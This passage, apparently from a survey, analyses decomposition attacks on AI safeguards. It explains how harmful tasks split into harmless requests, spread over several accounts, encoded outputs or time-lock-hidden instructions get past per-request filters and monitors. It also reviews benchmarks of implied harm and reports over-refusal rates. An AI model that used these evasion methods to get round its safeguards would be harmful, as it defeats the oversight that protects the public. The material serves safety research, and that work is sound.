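A limit on group size resembles a guard model because both check each request by itself. The manager's questions pass because each one satisfies the rule. The theorems prove that a system can apply a sensible rule correctly to every question and still reveal the secret. They don't prove that a user can always recover a forbidden answer from a chatbot's permitted ones, because a tracker depends on exact arithmetic, and nobody can add and subtract a chatbot's answers in this way.

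### Keeping a record of earlier questions

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, thought existing access controls were unsuited to this problem because they had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Denning and Schlörer similarly distinguish memoryless controls from audit-based ones, which check each new question against those already answered.

The simplest audit refuses any question about a group that overlaps too much with an earlier group. This stops trackers but also ordinary research, since anyone who has asked for the average salary of all employees can't then ask for the average among women. The audit expert, a more sophisticated method from Chin and Özsoyoğlu, keeps a table with one column per person. Its rows represent all the totals that users have learned or could calculate. If answering a new question would expose one person, updating the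 table produces a row with a 1 in that person's column and zeros everywhere else. The work for each question grows with the square of the number of people, so Denning and Schlörer thought the method might be practical for small databases.

Even so, the audit expert detects only exact disclosures about single individuals, and would let through a very good estimate of Anna's salary. The order of the questions also affects what it permits. Finding the largest set of totals the firm could safely release is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

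The audit expert works because linear algebra determines exactly which totals follow from which others. No comparable algebra determines which answers about chemistry are together enough to make a weapon, so a stateful monitor for a chatbot has to estimate this. The record must also cover everyone who might share answers. If the firm keeps a separate record for each manager, two managers can ask one question each and combine the answers.

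### Inexact answers

A database can also add random errors to its answers. If it draws a new error each time, a user can average the errors out by repeating the question, so a careful design always gives the same answer to the same question. In 2003 Dinur and Nissim showed that even then the errors must be surprisingly large to protect the data.

In *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain the result for an attacker who knows everything about the $n$ people in a database except one yes-or-no secret each, such as whether they have a certain disease. She can ask how many people in a group have it, and every answer is wrong by less than $\alpha n$. If she asks about every group, she can reconstruct the secret for all but $4\alpha n$ people. With errors of up to 5 per cent of $n$, she gets at least 80 per cent of the secrets right.

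She chooses any list of secrets whose counts are within $\alpha n$ of all the answers. If her list were wrong about more than $4\alpha n$ people, it would miss more than $2\alpha n$ people who have the disease or wrongly include more than $2\alpha n$ who don't. One of her questions was about exactly that group. Her list's count for the group would differ from the true count by more than $2\alpha n$. Since the answer was within $\alpha n$ of the true count, it would be more than $\alpha n$ from her list's count, and she would have rejected the list.

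Asking about every group takes $2^n$ questions, which is too many to ask even for a hundred people. But Dinur and Nissim proved that a number of random questions proportional to $n$ is enough if the errors are well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 for 10,000 people. Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

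The attack also works on real systems. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) used it to recover data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to protect privacy. The United States Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration in 2018 and, as a result, changed how it protected the 2020 census.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that many different databases may fit the same published statistics, so an attacker can't always tell which is the real one. The objection is fair when the answers are few or rough, but where the theorem's conditions hold, every database that fits the answers is right about most people. A system can also prevent reconstruction without protecting privacy. For example, secretly answering from a random half of the records would prevent reconstruction but could still expose everyone in that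 half.

### Privacy as a budget

The census now uses differential privacy, which limits how much any answer can depend on one person's record. A method satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every possible output,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(\text{output} \mid \text{data with Anna's record})}{P(\text{output} \mid \text{data without it})} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, an observer learns almost nothing from the output about whether Anna is in the data. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who regularly receives a count of staff in cancer treatment. The count looks harmless, but if it rises on the day someone joins the company, the employer can guess that the new employee is in treatment. Adding independent noise to each count would obscure the change.

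The losses from separate answers add up if the noise in each answer is independent, because the ratios multiply. The total loss from $k$ answers with the same $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one answer can shift the odds about Anna by at most 11 per cent, but ten answers can multiply them by up to 2.7, and a hundred by up to 22,000. Steinke shows that this bound is the best possible if it must hold without exception. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) sets out a better bound that applies if the designer accepts a tiny probability of a larger loss. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the exact guarantee when a user can choose each question after seeing the previous answers.

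Designers treat the total as a budget and divide it among the questions they want to answer. The guarantee holds even if the people asking pool their answers, and the system doesn't need to know who they are. Such a defence would be useful to chatbot companies, but it would be hard to copy. All users share the budget for a dataset, so each user's questions leave less for everyone else. A company that set a budget for a dangerous branch of chemistry would eventually have to turn away students because of what strangers had asked. Statisticians can also tolerate a slightly wrong average, whereas a chemist who gets deliberately wrong answers may be in danger.

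### A formal definition

For chatbots, the harmful result is a task that someone can now carry out, not a number that someone can calculate. Pramod and colleagues, who needed a precise definition for their benchmark of monitors, describe a decomposition attack as a sequence of requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ and a harmful aim $h$ such that

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

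The symbol $\models$ here means "is enough to accomplish". The requests together are enough to accomplish the harmful aim, but no single request is. The same two conditions can define harm from combined requests in general, including cases where nobody planned the combination.

Better training examples won't help a filter that judges each request separately, because each request in the attack is harmless on its own. The filter can stop the attack only by refusing some harmless requests.

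The definition leaves out what the person asking already knows. A burglar who knows when a family goes on holiday and that they have no dog needs only to learn who keeps the spare key. That answer completes his plan, though it would be harmless to give almost anyone else. Governments use a similar "mosaic" argument to keep individually harmless documents secret. Because the risk depends on what the person already knows, a chatbot can't rely on a fixed list of pieces of information that are safe on their own. Pramod and colleagues add that nobody can know every harmful aim in advance, so any written safety policy is incomplete.

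### Why filtering by meaning is incomplete

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give two reasons why a filter could not even recognise every individual text with a forbidden meaning. One is Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that had to recognise all harmful programs by what they do would need such an algorithm.

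The theorem is less conclusive than it sounds. It assumes programs with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers or to texts of limited length. It also applies only to a filter that is right about every program. Antivirus software is subject to the same theorem and still catches a great deal of malware.

Their other argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose that a model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and that the filter sees only the coded answer. The filter then can't tell an ordinary shopping list from a forbidden text encoded as one. If a coded text counts as harmful whenever the reader can decode it, and the filter doesn't know which codes the reader has, it can't safely approve any text, so it has to allow everything or nothing.

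The proof assumes a model that can apply any code without mistakes, which was optimistic in 2023 but is less so for a model that can run programs. It also assumes a filter that checks only the output. A filter that checked the request too might detect the instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover this case, and they also set aside filters that read the model's internal activity. The theorem rules out a perfect output-only filter, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary filter fails on the requests people send.

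A simpler argument applies to assembled harm and needs no code. Any complex text consists of simpler expressions and a structure that joins them. If a user asks for the expressions in separate conversations, each one can be permissible, and the structure never passes through the filter. This holds even for filters that look for fixed patterns instead of meanings.

The user, however, must supply the structure. Glukhov and colleagues say the argument doesn't make the alphabet dangerous, even though every harmful text consists of letters, because letters are useless to someone who doesn't already know the text. Splitting a task therefore helps a wrongdoer more when the difficulty lies in the pieces themselves than when it lies in knowing which pieces to ask for and how to join them. No theorem can settle where the difficulty lies in laboratory work or fraud. Glukhov and colleagues suggest treating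 the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, because security engineers are used to managing risks that they can't eliminate.

### Measuring what an answer gives away

A filter sorts answers into permissible and impermissible, but a permissible answer can still bring someone closer to a harmful goal. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much closer. They imagine an adversary who wants the answer to a forbidden question and compare how strongly she believes the right answer before and after talking to the model:

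$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \, \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm measures how much her belief has grown, and the factor in front gives more weight to cases where she ends up confident. If her belief in the right answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the leakage is about 2. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, it has also grown ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because her final belief is still very low.

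They tested the measure on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a guard model, Llama Guard 3, had flagged as unsafe. A small model acted as the adversary and asked a larger model harmless-looking subquestions, while the guard model checked both questions and answers. On the biology questions, the average leakage was 0.95 with one adversary model and 0.59 with another. A standard jailbreak method reached 0.43 and 0.28 with the same two models, and the guard model flagged it more often. In one of the chemistry comparisons, the difference was too small to show which method leaked more. The scores measure how much knowledge was passed on, not how dangerous it was, because choosing the right answer from a short list is much easier than making anything.

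Glukhov and colleagues then ask how leakage accumulates when a safeguard can't connect separate conversations. If it keeps the expected leakage of each answer below $\varepsilon$, they prove that

$$\text{leakage from } k \text{ answers} \le k\varepsilon + \text{dependence between the answers}.$$

In Anna's case, almost all the leakage comes from the last term, the dependence between the two totals: anyone who knew her salary could calculate one from the other. Someone who hears only that ten salaries total 612,000, or only the figure of 548,000, learns little about hers. A safeguard that limits only what each answer leaks on its own may therefore miss most of the leakage.

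If the dependence term is zero, the safeguard can divide a total leakage allowance among the questions, much as in differential privacy. Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that returns the model's answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose the company accepts a total leakage of 0.5 over ten questions, and the most revealing single answer would leak 1. Each answer then has an allowance of 0.05, so $t$ is 0.05 and the model answers one question in twenty. Honest users also lose 95 per cent of the model's usefulness wherever the company applies the safeguard.

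They also derive an upper limit on how useful a system can be if its safeguard meets the leakage bound. The limit barely affects users such as poets, whose questions have little to do with the forbidden ones, but it is tight for users such as toxicologists, who want to know nearly the same things as the adversary.

The trade-off is real, but the proof assumes that a company can list the forbidden questions, knows roughly what adversaries already believe and wants a guarantee that holds against the worst of them. It also assumes that the safeguard treats all users alike. A company that could verify a user was a toxicologist might give her full answers and keep the strict limit for unverified users. The guarantee covers only $k$ questions, so it gives little protection if a user can restart the count by opening a new account.

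### Filters that are weaker than the model

A company that checks every message will want a filter that uses much less computation than the model itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter can fail completely. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic lock that anyone can close quickly but that takes a fixed amount of computation to open. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from the innocent ones. Each harmful prompt contains an instruction behind such a lock, which the model has time to open but the filter does not.

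The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that the filter can't inspect the model's internal workings. It shows that some model of this kind exists. Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way, since it looks for hidden puzzles and follows any instructions it finds inside them. They defend it by citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to steal over 60 million dollars in 2016.

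They have a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This result is even further from practice, because they construct the standard of harm as well as the model.

The theorem's setting also differs from that of a company policing its customers, because the theorem assumes that nobody trusts the model and that the filter sees it only from outside. It therefore doesn't cover OpenAI's classifiers that read GPT-6 Astra's internal activity. The result is more worrying for a regulator or a business customer who has to filter someone else's model.

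It is also less relevant to split tasks than its title suggests. The locked instruction is inside the prompt, so a filter with enough computing time could find it. Extra computing time wouldn't help with a question about a spare key, because nothing is locked inside it. But a monitor with very little computing time might detect the burglary if it had all the questions.

### How evidence accumulates

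A monitor that keeps a record also combines many small facts about a user to infer something he would rather hide, as the manager combined totals to learn Anna's salary. The ratios for independent pieces multiply, as they did in Steinke's proof and for the stranger's questions about number 12.

Suppose that one user in 100,000 is a wrongdoer, and that a wrongdoer is three times as likely as anyone else to send each of a certain set of requests. After $m$ such requests, the odds that the user is a wrongdoer are

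$$\frac{1}{99{,}999} \times 3^m.$$

Five requests multiply the odds by 243, which raises the probability to about 0.24 per cent. Ten requests raise it to about 37 per cent.

Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are wrongdoers. If a wrongdoer has a 90 per cent chance of sending each of ten requests, and an innocent user has a 30 per cent chance, three or four of the wrongdoers will send all ten. So will about six of the innocent users, because $0.3^{10}$ is about six in a million.

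This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but a chemistry course can link them, much as house-sitting linked the stranger's questions. Suppose 1,000 of the million users are taking a course that covers all ten topics, and are as likely as a wrongdoer to send each request. About 349 of them will send all ten. The probability that a user who has sent all ten is a wrongdoer then falls from 37 per cent to about 1 per cent.

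The students are so few that they hardly affect the figures for any single request, which a wrongdoer is still almost exactly three times as likely to send as anyone else. A company that tested requests one by one would therefore see no difference between the two situations. Waiting for more requests on the same syllabus would not help either. There are 1,000 students and ten wrongdoers, so the probability that a user is a wrongdoer can never rise above ten in 1,010, however many of these requests the user sends.

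A request that the course doesn't explain does help a monitor tell a wrongdoer from a student. Suppose a user who has sent all ten also asks which suppliers never check who their customers are, and a wrongdoer is twenty times as likely as a student to ask that. The probability that the user is a wrongdoer then rises from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. One such question is stronger evidence than any number of further questions about chemistry. A monitor should therefore look for the most plausible innocent explanation and check what it leaves unexplained, instead of adding up suspicious topics.

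Spreading the requests over several accounts hides the evidence, just as asking ten listeners one question each hid it in the stranger's case. If a wrongdoer sends five requests from each of two accounts, a monitor that treats the accounts as two people assigns each only a 0.24 per cent probability of belonging to a wrongdoer.

Joining the accounts would restore the 37 per cent, provided that they belong to one person. The monitor can't determine that from the requests alone. If ten randomly chosen innocent users each have a 30 per cent chance of sending any given request, the chance that all ten requests appear somewhere among them is about 75 per cent, so most such groups would look like one person with a complete plan. The company needs separate evidence that the accounts belong together, such as a shared payment card. A shared internet connection is weaker evidence, since the whole chemistry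 class might use the same one.

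## Tests with single requests whose harm is implied

Linking accounts helps only when someone has spread a harmful task over several messages. Implied harm can be complete in a single message, which makes it easier to test. Researchers collect messages, ask people to label each one as harmful or harmless, and count how often a model's judgment matches the label. The results depend heavily on the labels, and people often disagree about what a message implies. A model can also match a label for the wrong reason, or identify the implied harm correctly but still answer as if it weren't there.

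### Hostility without slurs

Many of the early tests concern attacks on social groups. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected 4.7 million tweets that American hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017. They kept tweets containing words typical of each ideology, then removed the openly abusive ones with a classifier and lists of slurs. Three paid online workers labelled each of about 19,000 tweets. By majority vote, 4,909 were implicitly hateful, 13,291 were not hateful, and 933 were explicitly hateful tweets that the filter had missed.

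All three workers agreed on only 45.6 per cent of the tweets, although at least two agreed on 95.3 per cent. Two workers picked at random would therefore have given the same label to about 62 per cent. Agreement fell below 30 per cent when workers had to sort the implicit tweets into six kinds, such as irony, threats and claims that a group is inferior. ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants for that task instead, and they reached a kappa of 0.61. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect.)

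The best classifier was a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained on these tweets. It scored 70.4 out of 100 on F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). Google's ready-made toxicity detector, Perspective API, scored 55.2.

ElSherief and colleagues also examined 100 hateful tweets that the classifier had missed. Nineteen depended on the connection between two statements. For example, "I like him and he's white" contains no hostile word, but it suggests that the writer likes him because he is white. Fifteen used coded symbols, such as the triple brackets that antisemites put around references to Jews. The classifier also raised false alarms over words such as "Jew" and "Black", because they occur so often in hateful tweets that it had learned to associate them with hate.

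Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tried to remove that shortcut in *ToxiGen*. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. About half the statements about each group are toxic and the rest are benign, so the mention of a group no longer predicts the label. For a smaller, harder subset, they steered GPT-3 towards statements that a classifier would misclassify.

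Nobody read most of these statements before they were labelled. Each has the label of the prompt that produced it, but GPT-3 did not always write the kind of statement the prompt was meant to produce. In a check of 125 prompts, annotators agreed with the toxic label for only 68 per cent of the statements that GPT-3 wrote in the ordinary way, and for 40 per cent of those it wrote against the classifier. People labelled a separate test set of 792 statements, and all three annotators agreed on 55 per cent of them.

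Training on ToxiGen, a dataset of text generated by GPT-3, raised one hate-speech classifier's AUC from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's test set, but only from 0.60 to 0.67 on the human-written tweets of Latent Hatred. The classifier probably learned more about GPT-3's writing style than about how people hint at hatred.

Both collections also use "implicit" loosely. Hartvigsen and colleagues count a statement as implicit if it contains no profanity, slur or swear word, a definition that 98 per cent of their statements meet. Latent Hatred gives "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as an example of an implicit threat, although the demand is explicit. Implicature is a narrower category. Scores on these datasets therefore mix two abilities, recognising hostility in polite words and inferring hostility that the words don't express.

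Larger models have not solved the problem. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) still describes implicit hate as far harder to detect than explicit hate, and notes that most tests present posts without context. In its approach, a language model writes background information about each post, and a classifier takes both as input. This is sensible if the difficulty is an unfamiliar name or event, but the language model can't supply who was speaking to whom, which is often the most important fact.

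*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Zeng and colleagues that GPT-4o often misinterpreted hateful metaphors. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the newest models may not fail as often.

Coded language is a further problem because an outsider may not know the code. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tests whether models can spot it in Chinese online reviews, where the stakes are low but the technique is the same. The test gave each model a definition and some examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews, and a small Qwen model had the smallest share of its flags turn out wrong. Some of these differences may only reflect how readily each model flags a review.

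### Harmless text with a harmless image

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, a test of 10,000 memes, around cases where the meaning depends on the picture and caption together. For example, "love the way you smell today" is a compliment beside a picture of a rose and an insult beside a picture of a skunk. For many of the hateful memes, they added a harmless variant with a different picture or caption, so that a model could not score well by looking at only one of the two. People classified about 85 per cent of the memes correctly, compared with about 65 per cent for the best model at the time.

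Some later tests of chatbots lacked this precaution. *VLSBench* (2024) described a flaw it calls visual leakage, in which the text alone reveals the harm, so a model can pass without using the picture. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's safety behaviour can follow cues in the text or the picture alone rather than their joint meaning. It includes text-only versions of its examples for comparison.

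*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) also uses matched variants, but for training. It keeps the text fixed and changes the picture. For example, a request for help planning an event is harmless by itself, but less so beside a photograph of a riot. Models may overlook a picture that makes a request harmful, or overreact to a sensitive picture that doesn't. After training on the matched examples, three types of model were better at recognizing harmful combinations and at balancing safety against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

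*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) pairs pictures with text, each carefully chosen to be innocent on its own. In one example, the picture is a view of the ground from a rooftop and the text asks the model to encourage exploring new worlds. Together they suggest that the user is thinking of jumping. The researchers wrote 167 such items by hand, and commercial safety filters rated about 95 per cent of the inputs as safe. GPT-4V gave the most safe answers, at 53 per cent, and the median for the other models was about 24 per cent. All fifteen models in the comparison are now old.

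The researchers also used GPT-4o to produce items. From 2,000 photographs they got 102 usable questions, which were easier than the handwritten ones. Gemini 1.5 answered 75 per cent of them safely, compared with 52 per cent of the handwritten items. Machine-written tests of implied harm may therefore overstate a model's safety.

Two outside researchers checked the handwritten items and disagreed with only 1.8 per cent. Agreement appears much higher than on the hateful tweets, but the task was easier. Each item came with a warning that explained the danger, a safe answer and an unsafe answer, and the researchers had to say which answer was safe. They confirmed that the intended interpretation made sense once it was pointed out, but they might not have found it themselves. The team had also dropped every item that its members did not approve unanimously. The label doesn't account for harmless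 senders, such as an advertising copywriter who sends the same rooftop photograph with the same words.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple, 2026) presents a test that can show where a model goes wrong. It has 8,187 pairs of real photographs and short texts. Each photograph, text and pair has its own label of safe, unsafe or borderline. Borderline material touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, as a history question might. Annotators agreed well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 (another measure of agreement beyond chance).

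Models labelled about 90 per cent of the pairs correctly when the photograph, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but between 20 and 55 per cent when the photograph and the text were each safe and the pair was unsafe. In 34 per cent of all errors on pairs, the model had labelled both the photograph and the text correctly.

Palaskar and colleagues conclude that current models lack the ability to combine the two. The 34 per cent is good evidence that some failures arise only at that step, but in the other two-thirds of the errors the model misjudged at least one half. A correct label for a photograph also doesn't prove that the model understood it, since a model can rightly call a rooftop view safe without noticing that the photographer is standing at the edge.

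The most relevant result is based on very few examples. Palaskar and colleagues report 126 comparisons between annotators for pairs with two safe halves and an unsafe combination. Three annotators make three comparisons for each item, so there were only about 42 such pairs, and a score of 55 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The text was unsafe by itself in 2,401 of the 2,689 unsafe pairs, or 89 per cent, so the overall VLSU score mainly measures how well models recognise open harm.

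*MSTS* (2025) has more relevant material, with 400 prompts whose full unsafe meaning appears only when the text and image are combined. But all 400 are unsafe, so a program that labelled everything unsafe would get a perfect score. Palaskar and colleagues ran the same models on both tests, treating borderline pairs as safe. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the composition of the tests.

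| Model | MSTS: correct labels (%) | VLSU: correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V | 99.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 97.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 | 89.8 | 81.6 |
| o1 | 73.8 | 83.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.5 | 81.6 |
| Label everything unsafe | 100 | 33 |
| Label everything safe | 0 | 67 |

GLM-4.1V scores almost perfectly on MSTS because it flags nearly everything, and on VLSU it does little better than a program that always answers "unsafe". Haiku 4.5 does well on VLSU but misses half of the prompts in MSTS, where the harm lies in the combination. Neither score alone is a good measure of how well a model recognizes implied harm. Among these models, the evidence is strongest for GPT-5, which does well on both, though a stricter test would pair each unsafe combination with a similar harmless one, as Hateful Memes did.

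*MSTS* also tested the answers that models write. It found some models to be "safe by accident", because they failed to understand even simple prompts. As such a model gets better at understanding pictures, it may start to give dangerous advice about them, so its safety score may fall before it rises. A developer who watched only that score could think the model's judgement had got worse. Models also gave safer answers when they got the same content as text alone, and more unsafe answers to prompts in languages other than English.

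### Danger to the person asking

In some requests, like the rooftop example, the person at risk is the user. The best-known case comes from *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). A user mentions having just lost a job and then asks which bridges in New York are taller than a certain height. Some chatbots, including commercial ones that present themselves as therapists, named bridges instead of asking whether the user was safe.

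Neither sentence is alarming by itself. Together they are alarming because a hearer assumes they are related, following Grice's maxim of relation. A person who has lost a job may want to go sightseeing, or may be an engineer looking for work, so the request doesn't establish that the user is suicidal. But it makes the possibility serious enough to ask about, since the question would barely inconvenience a sightseer.

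A retest with the original question would now be weak evidence, because the question has been quoted so widely that a newer model may have been trained on it along with the right answer. Failures from 2025 are also a poor guide to the newest models, since OpenAI now tests its models on conversations that refer to self-harm indirectly. A more informative retest would replace both the job loss and the question about bridges, for example with a divorce and a question about medicines.

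The retest would also need a harmless version of each question. VLSU includes a photograph with a question about how high something is from the top, and its annotators judged the pair safe. The same words after news of a bereavement might deserve a different label. A chatbot that added a helpline number to every question about heights would pass Moore and colleagues' test without connecting the question to the bad news. Comparing its answers with and without the bad news would show this.

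Other work tests whether models can recognise distress at all. Oram, Padole and colleagues (2025), in *PRIME*, made three sets of about 1,400 items from Reddit posts about mental health. GPT-5 wrote the second half of each item. In the first set, a model has to decide whether two speakers agree. In the other two, it reads a post and decides whether a statement about the writer's feelings or underlying beliefs is definitely true, definitely false or possibly true. A psychiatrist and a psychologist labelled these two sets, with agreement (kappa) of 0.72 and 0.68.

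The tests compared twelve small open models with a human baseline set by two computer science students. The best model scored 96 per cent on agreement, the same as the students, 77 per cent on feelings, against their 78, and 71 per cent on underlying beliefs, against their 68. Even small models can therefore do this kind of reading about as well as people without clinical training.

However, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen3-4B scored 77 per cent on feelings when the prompt included three worked examples, and zero when it had to reason step by step first. Oram and colleagues attribute similar zeros elsewhere to long prompts that confused the models about the task. Such a score is better evidence of how well a model follows instructions than of how well it understands distress.

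The posts are also easier to judge than the bridge question. In a typical one, the writer says outright that she feels lonely and really depressed, and the model has to judge whether she may have symptoms of depression. Before labelling, Oram and colleagues removed disturbing content and rewrote posts whose meaning was unclear. That is a reasonable way to produce a clean test, but it probably excluded many of the people in greatest danger and most of those who only hinted at it. The model also only has to label each post, so the test can't show whether it would have asked if the user was safe or offered a list of bridges.

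### False premises in medical questions

A false assumption in a question can harm the person asking, even if nobody intends harm. For example, a patient may ask what to eat now that chemotherapy can no longer help her. If she is wrong about the chemotherapy, a chatbot that only recommends a diet goes along with her mistake, and she may miss out on a treatment that works, even if the dietary advice is good.

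Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested leading models with *Cancer-Myth*, a set of 585 doctor-checked questions that each assume something false about cancer. No model fully corrected the false assumption in even half of the cases. The other answers left at least part of it uncorrected, and often gave advice that would have been sound if the assumption had been true.

That rate would be too pessimistic for ordinary patients' questions, because the researchers deliberately looked for questions that models handle badly. It still fits the prediction from linguistics that models tend to go along with a false premise when a user just wants an answer.

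Zhu and colleagues found that instructing models to look for false premises before answering increased the number of corrections, but also led the models to dispute true premises. An unfounded objection may be as harmful to a patient as a missed false premise, since it could persuade her to doubt what her doctor correctly told her. Tests that contain only false premises can't measure how often models make this error, just as MSTS can't measure false alarms.

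Graders also have to decide what counts as a correction. The chatbot might give the patient her dietary advice and mention in passing that some people in her position respond well to another course of chemotherapy. Everything in the answer is true, and the remark about chemotherapy contradicts her premise, but she may not notice. The answer would pass a test that checks only for accuracy but fail one that requires an explicit correction. The stricter test seems better because the reader is frightened.

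### Recognising an implication and acting on it

A model that doesn't object to a loaded question may have missed the premise, or may have recognised it without mentioning it. Most tests don't distinguish between the two. Ma and colleagues found in their survey that researchers commonly test models by asking them to choose the correct interpretation from a list. This is a good test of whether a model can recognise an implication, but a user in trouble doesn't supply a list, so the model has to detect the implication unprompted while answering the request.

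A model's measured ability to recognise an implication depends on how the researcher asks. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of whether models can decode the private language of extremist groups, describes earlier work by Mendelsohn and colleagues on a glossary of 300 antisemitic dogwhistles. Models were better at giving the hidden meanings when the prompt explained what a dogwhistle is. Palaskar and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-4o, whose F1 score rose from 46 to 54 when they told it to assess the photograph, the text and then the combination. Stronger models barely changed with the same instruction, presumably because they already made these assessments without being told, whereas some of GPT-4o's errors came from not making them.

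*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* tested models on the same items in two formats, once by having them write their own answers and once by having them choose among four options. The models' ranking on multiple choice did not fully match their ranking on the safety of their written answers. This is consistent with a gap between recognising a good answer and producing one. However, the correct multiple-choice option had to be useful as well as safe, so the two rankings did not measure quite the same thing.

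VLSU comes closer to a separation. Besides asking models for labels, Palaskar and colleagues had two of them answer the requests twice, once with an instruction that stressed harmlessness and once with an instruction that stressed helpfulness. Gemini 1.5 refused 91 per cent of unsafe requests under the first instruction and 54 per cent under the second. So the same model answered at least 37 per cent of the unsafe requests under the second instruction after refusing those same requests under the first.

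It would be wrong to conclude that Gemini recognised the danger in all of those requests and then ignored it. Under the harmlessness instruction, it also refused 35 per cent of safe requests, compared with 5 per cent under the helpfulness instruction. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Its measure of the former is

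$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate for unsafe requests}) - z(\text{refusal rate for safe requests}),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives 0, and larger values mean better discrimination. For Gemini 1.5, $d'$ works out at 1.7 under the harmlessness instruction and 1.8 under the other. It told safe from unsafe equally well both times, and the instruction only changed how suspicious it had to be before it refused.

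When told to be helpful, the other model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, refused fewer unsafe requests (58 per cent instead of 71) but more safe ones (23 per cent instead of 13). Its $d'$ fell from 1.7 to 0.9, so the instruction made it worse at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, as well as moving its threshold for refusing. These figures cover all the unsafe requests in VLSU, most of which have openly unsafe text, so the effect on implied harm could be larger or smaller.

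Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* that current models which refuse to express open prejudice can still produce prejudice when it is only implied.

The overall rate of unsafe answers can't reveal which ability is missing. Let $r$ be the share of harmful requests whose implication a model can explain when asked. Let $g$ be the share of those that it nevertheless answers unsafely, and $u$ the share of unsafe answers among the requests it can't explain. The overall rate is then

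$$F = r\,g + (1-r)\,u.$$

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 40 per cent of a test. It might understand every request but ignore the implication in 40 per cent of them. Or it might understand only half, handle those well, and give unsafe answers to 80 per cent of the rest. Training in pragmatics would not help the first model, which needs training in how to respond. The second needs to understand more requests, and a stricter policy would mostly make it refuse at random. The models that *MSTS* describes as safe by accident are a further case, with a low $r$ and a low $u$.

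To estimate the three numbers, a researcher would have to give the same model each request twice, in separate conversations. One conversation would contain only the request, as a user would send it. In the other, the researcher would ask what the request suggests about the person who wrote it. If both questions were in one conversation, asking about the implication first would tell the model that there is one. VLSU reports labels and refusals as separate totals, so it can't show whether a model refused the same requests it labelled correctly.

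Grading the free answers also introduces errors. In *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, GPT-4V as an automatic judge agreed with people about safety in only 82 per cent of cases, even though it was given the warning and a model answer. *MSTS* found even the best safety classifiers inadequate for the same job. A judge that misses an implication will pass answers that miss it too, so $g$ and $u$ will be underestimated. People therefore still need to read at least a sample of the answers. Several people should read each one, because the disagreements over hateful tweets show that a single reader's opinion is weak evidence.

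## Experiments with harmful tasks spread over several requests

Researchers can test how dividing a harmful task affects refusals by giving a model the task once whole and once in pieces, then comparing the results. The first such experiments used models that only produce text or images. Later ones use agents, which are models that can also operate software, so researchers can check whether the agent completed the harmful task.

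### Two safe models together

Before releasing a model, developers usually test whether someone could misuse that model alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) were the first to show that models can be dangerous together even if each passes such a test. They credit Glukhov and colleagues with arguing earlier that harmless answers from a single model can add up to a harmful result, and they extend this argument to combinations of models with different weaknesses.

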